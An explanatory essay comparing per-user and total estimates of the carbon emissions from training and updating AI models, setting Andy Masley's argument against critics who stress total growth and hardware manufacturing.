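The blogger Andy Masley thinks most coverage makes training sound far worse than it is. Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* compares training with manufacturing a product, and argues that a model's training emissions mean little until they are divided among its users. Masley estimates that training a current leading model emits 40,000 to 120,000 tonnes of CO2, with 80,000 as a middle figure. Divided among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time, that is 89 grams each, about half the emissions from making a CD. For Grok 4, which xAI trained largely on gas turbines, the estimate is 154,000 tonnes, or 171 grams each if divided among the same number of users.

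Accounting for the omissions described earlier does little to weaken the argument. If experiments and other work multiply the middle figure by four to ten, it is still only 360 to 890 grams per user, or 1.4 to 3.6 kilograms a year for four such models. Masley also considers manufacturing and failed runs, and doubles the estimate for GPT-4 to allow for them.

This argument is weaker for models with few users. Training Olmo 3's small reasoning model and updating it eleven times would emit about 205 tonnes on Texas's electricity supply, excluding experiments. If a newspaper did this for 100,000 readers, the emissions would be 2 kilograms per reader over three years, or about 11 kilograms if experiments were included for every run. The emissions per user are many times higher than Masley's figure, although the total is a few hundred times lower.

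The computer scientist Wim Vanderbauwhede took the opposing view in August 2026, arguing that total growth and manufacturing are what count. Google's latest figures support this view. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's emissions rose by 18%, the largest annual increase it has reported, mostly because of manufacturing AI hardware. Google's electricity use rose by 37%, even as its data centres became more efficient.

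Manufacturing emissions look more important in company reports than in estimates for a single training run, partly because the accounting differs. An estimate for one run includes only a small share of each chip's manufacturing emissions, but the GHG Protocol requires a company to count all of them in the year it buys the chip. A company that is rapidly buying hardware therefore reports a jump in emissions, even though it will use the chips for years.

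Estimates of the total vary widely. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* estimates that the world's data centres emitted 286 million tonnes in 2025, with 23% from manufacturing and construction, and attributes 43 to 60 million tonnes to AI. If electricity grids don't get cleaner, it projects that the data-centre total will reach 643 million tonnes by 2030. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes emissions as depending on whether grids get cleaner faster than demand grows, and warns that cleaner grids don't reduce emissions from gas plants built for data centres.

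A study of AI use across the American economy gives a much lower figure. Continued growth in AI use could add 896,000 tonnes a year, or 0.02% of national emissions, according to IOP Publishing. That looks too low for AI's whole footprint, because training Grok 4 alone would account for 17% of the estimate, and xAI's planned power plant in Mississippi could emit more than six times that amount each year.

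Other estimates look too high. The climate-economy model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) starts with 220 million tonnes of emissions for AI in 2020. This is an estimate for all data centres, used as a stand-in for AI, and is about four times Allianz's figure for AI in 2025. But the model's basic reasoning doesn't depend on that number. It assumes that data centres become about 8% more energy-efficient each year, so their energy use rises whenever investment in AI grows faster than that.

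The two sides can accept the same figures, because 89 grams for each of 900 million people is 80,000 tonnes. They differ on three premises:

- **What to divide by.** Masley asks whether one person should feel bad about using a chatbot, so emissions per user are the right measure. Someone setting a national carbon budget needs the total.
- **What to count.** Masley's main comparison covers one model. The opposing view covers every model, all everyday use and the hardware bought for future work.
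- **What to compare it with.** Masley compares training with other popular products, such as iPhones, whose manufacture emits 80,000 tonnes in two or three days. For those worried about growth, the comparison is with AI's own emissions a year earlier.

Masley concedes part of the second point, expecting all AI training together to reach perhaps whole percentage points of American electricity use.

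The totals don't show that final training runs are the main problem. An 80,000-tonne run is less than 0.2% of Allianz's estimate for AI, and fifty such runs a year would emit 4 million tonnes, or 7 to 9% of it. If experiments emit four to ten times as much as the final runs, they would add 16 to 40 million tonnes, which could be anywhere from about a quarter to most of AI's footprint. Nobody outside the companies can tell where in that range the true figure lies, and that is a better reason for reporting development compute than the size of any single run.

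An update's emissions can seem large or small depending on whether they are measured in total or per user. An update that took a twentieth of the energy of an 80,000-tonne training run would emit 4,000 tonnes, or about 4 grams per user. The per-user figure is too small to give anyone a reason to stop using the model, but the total is large enough for a regulator to ask the company whether the update improved the model's answers.
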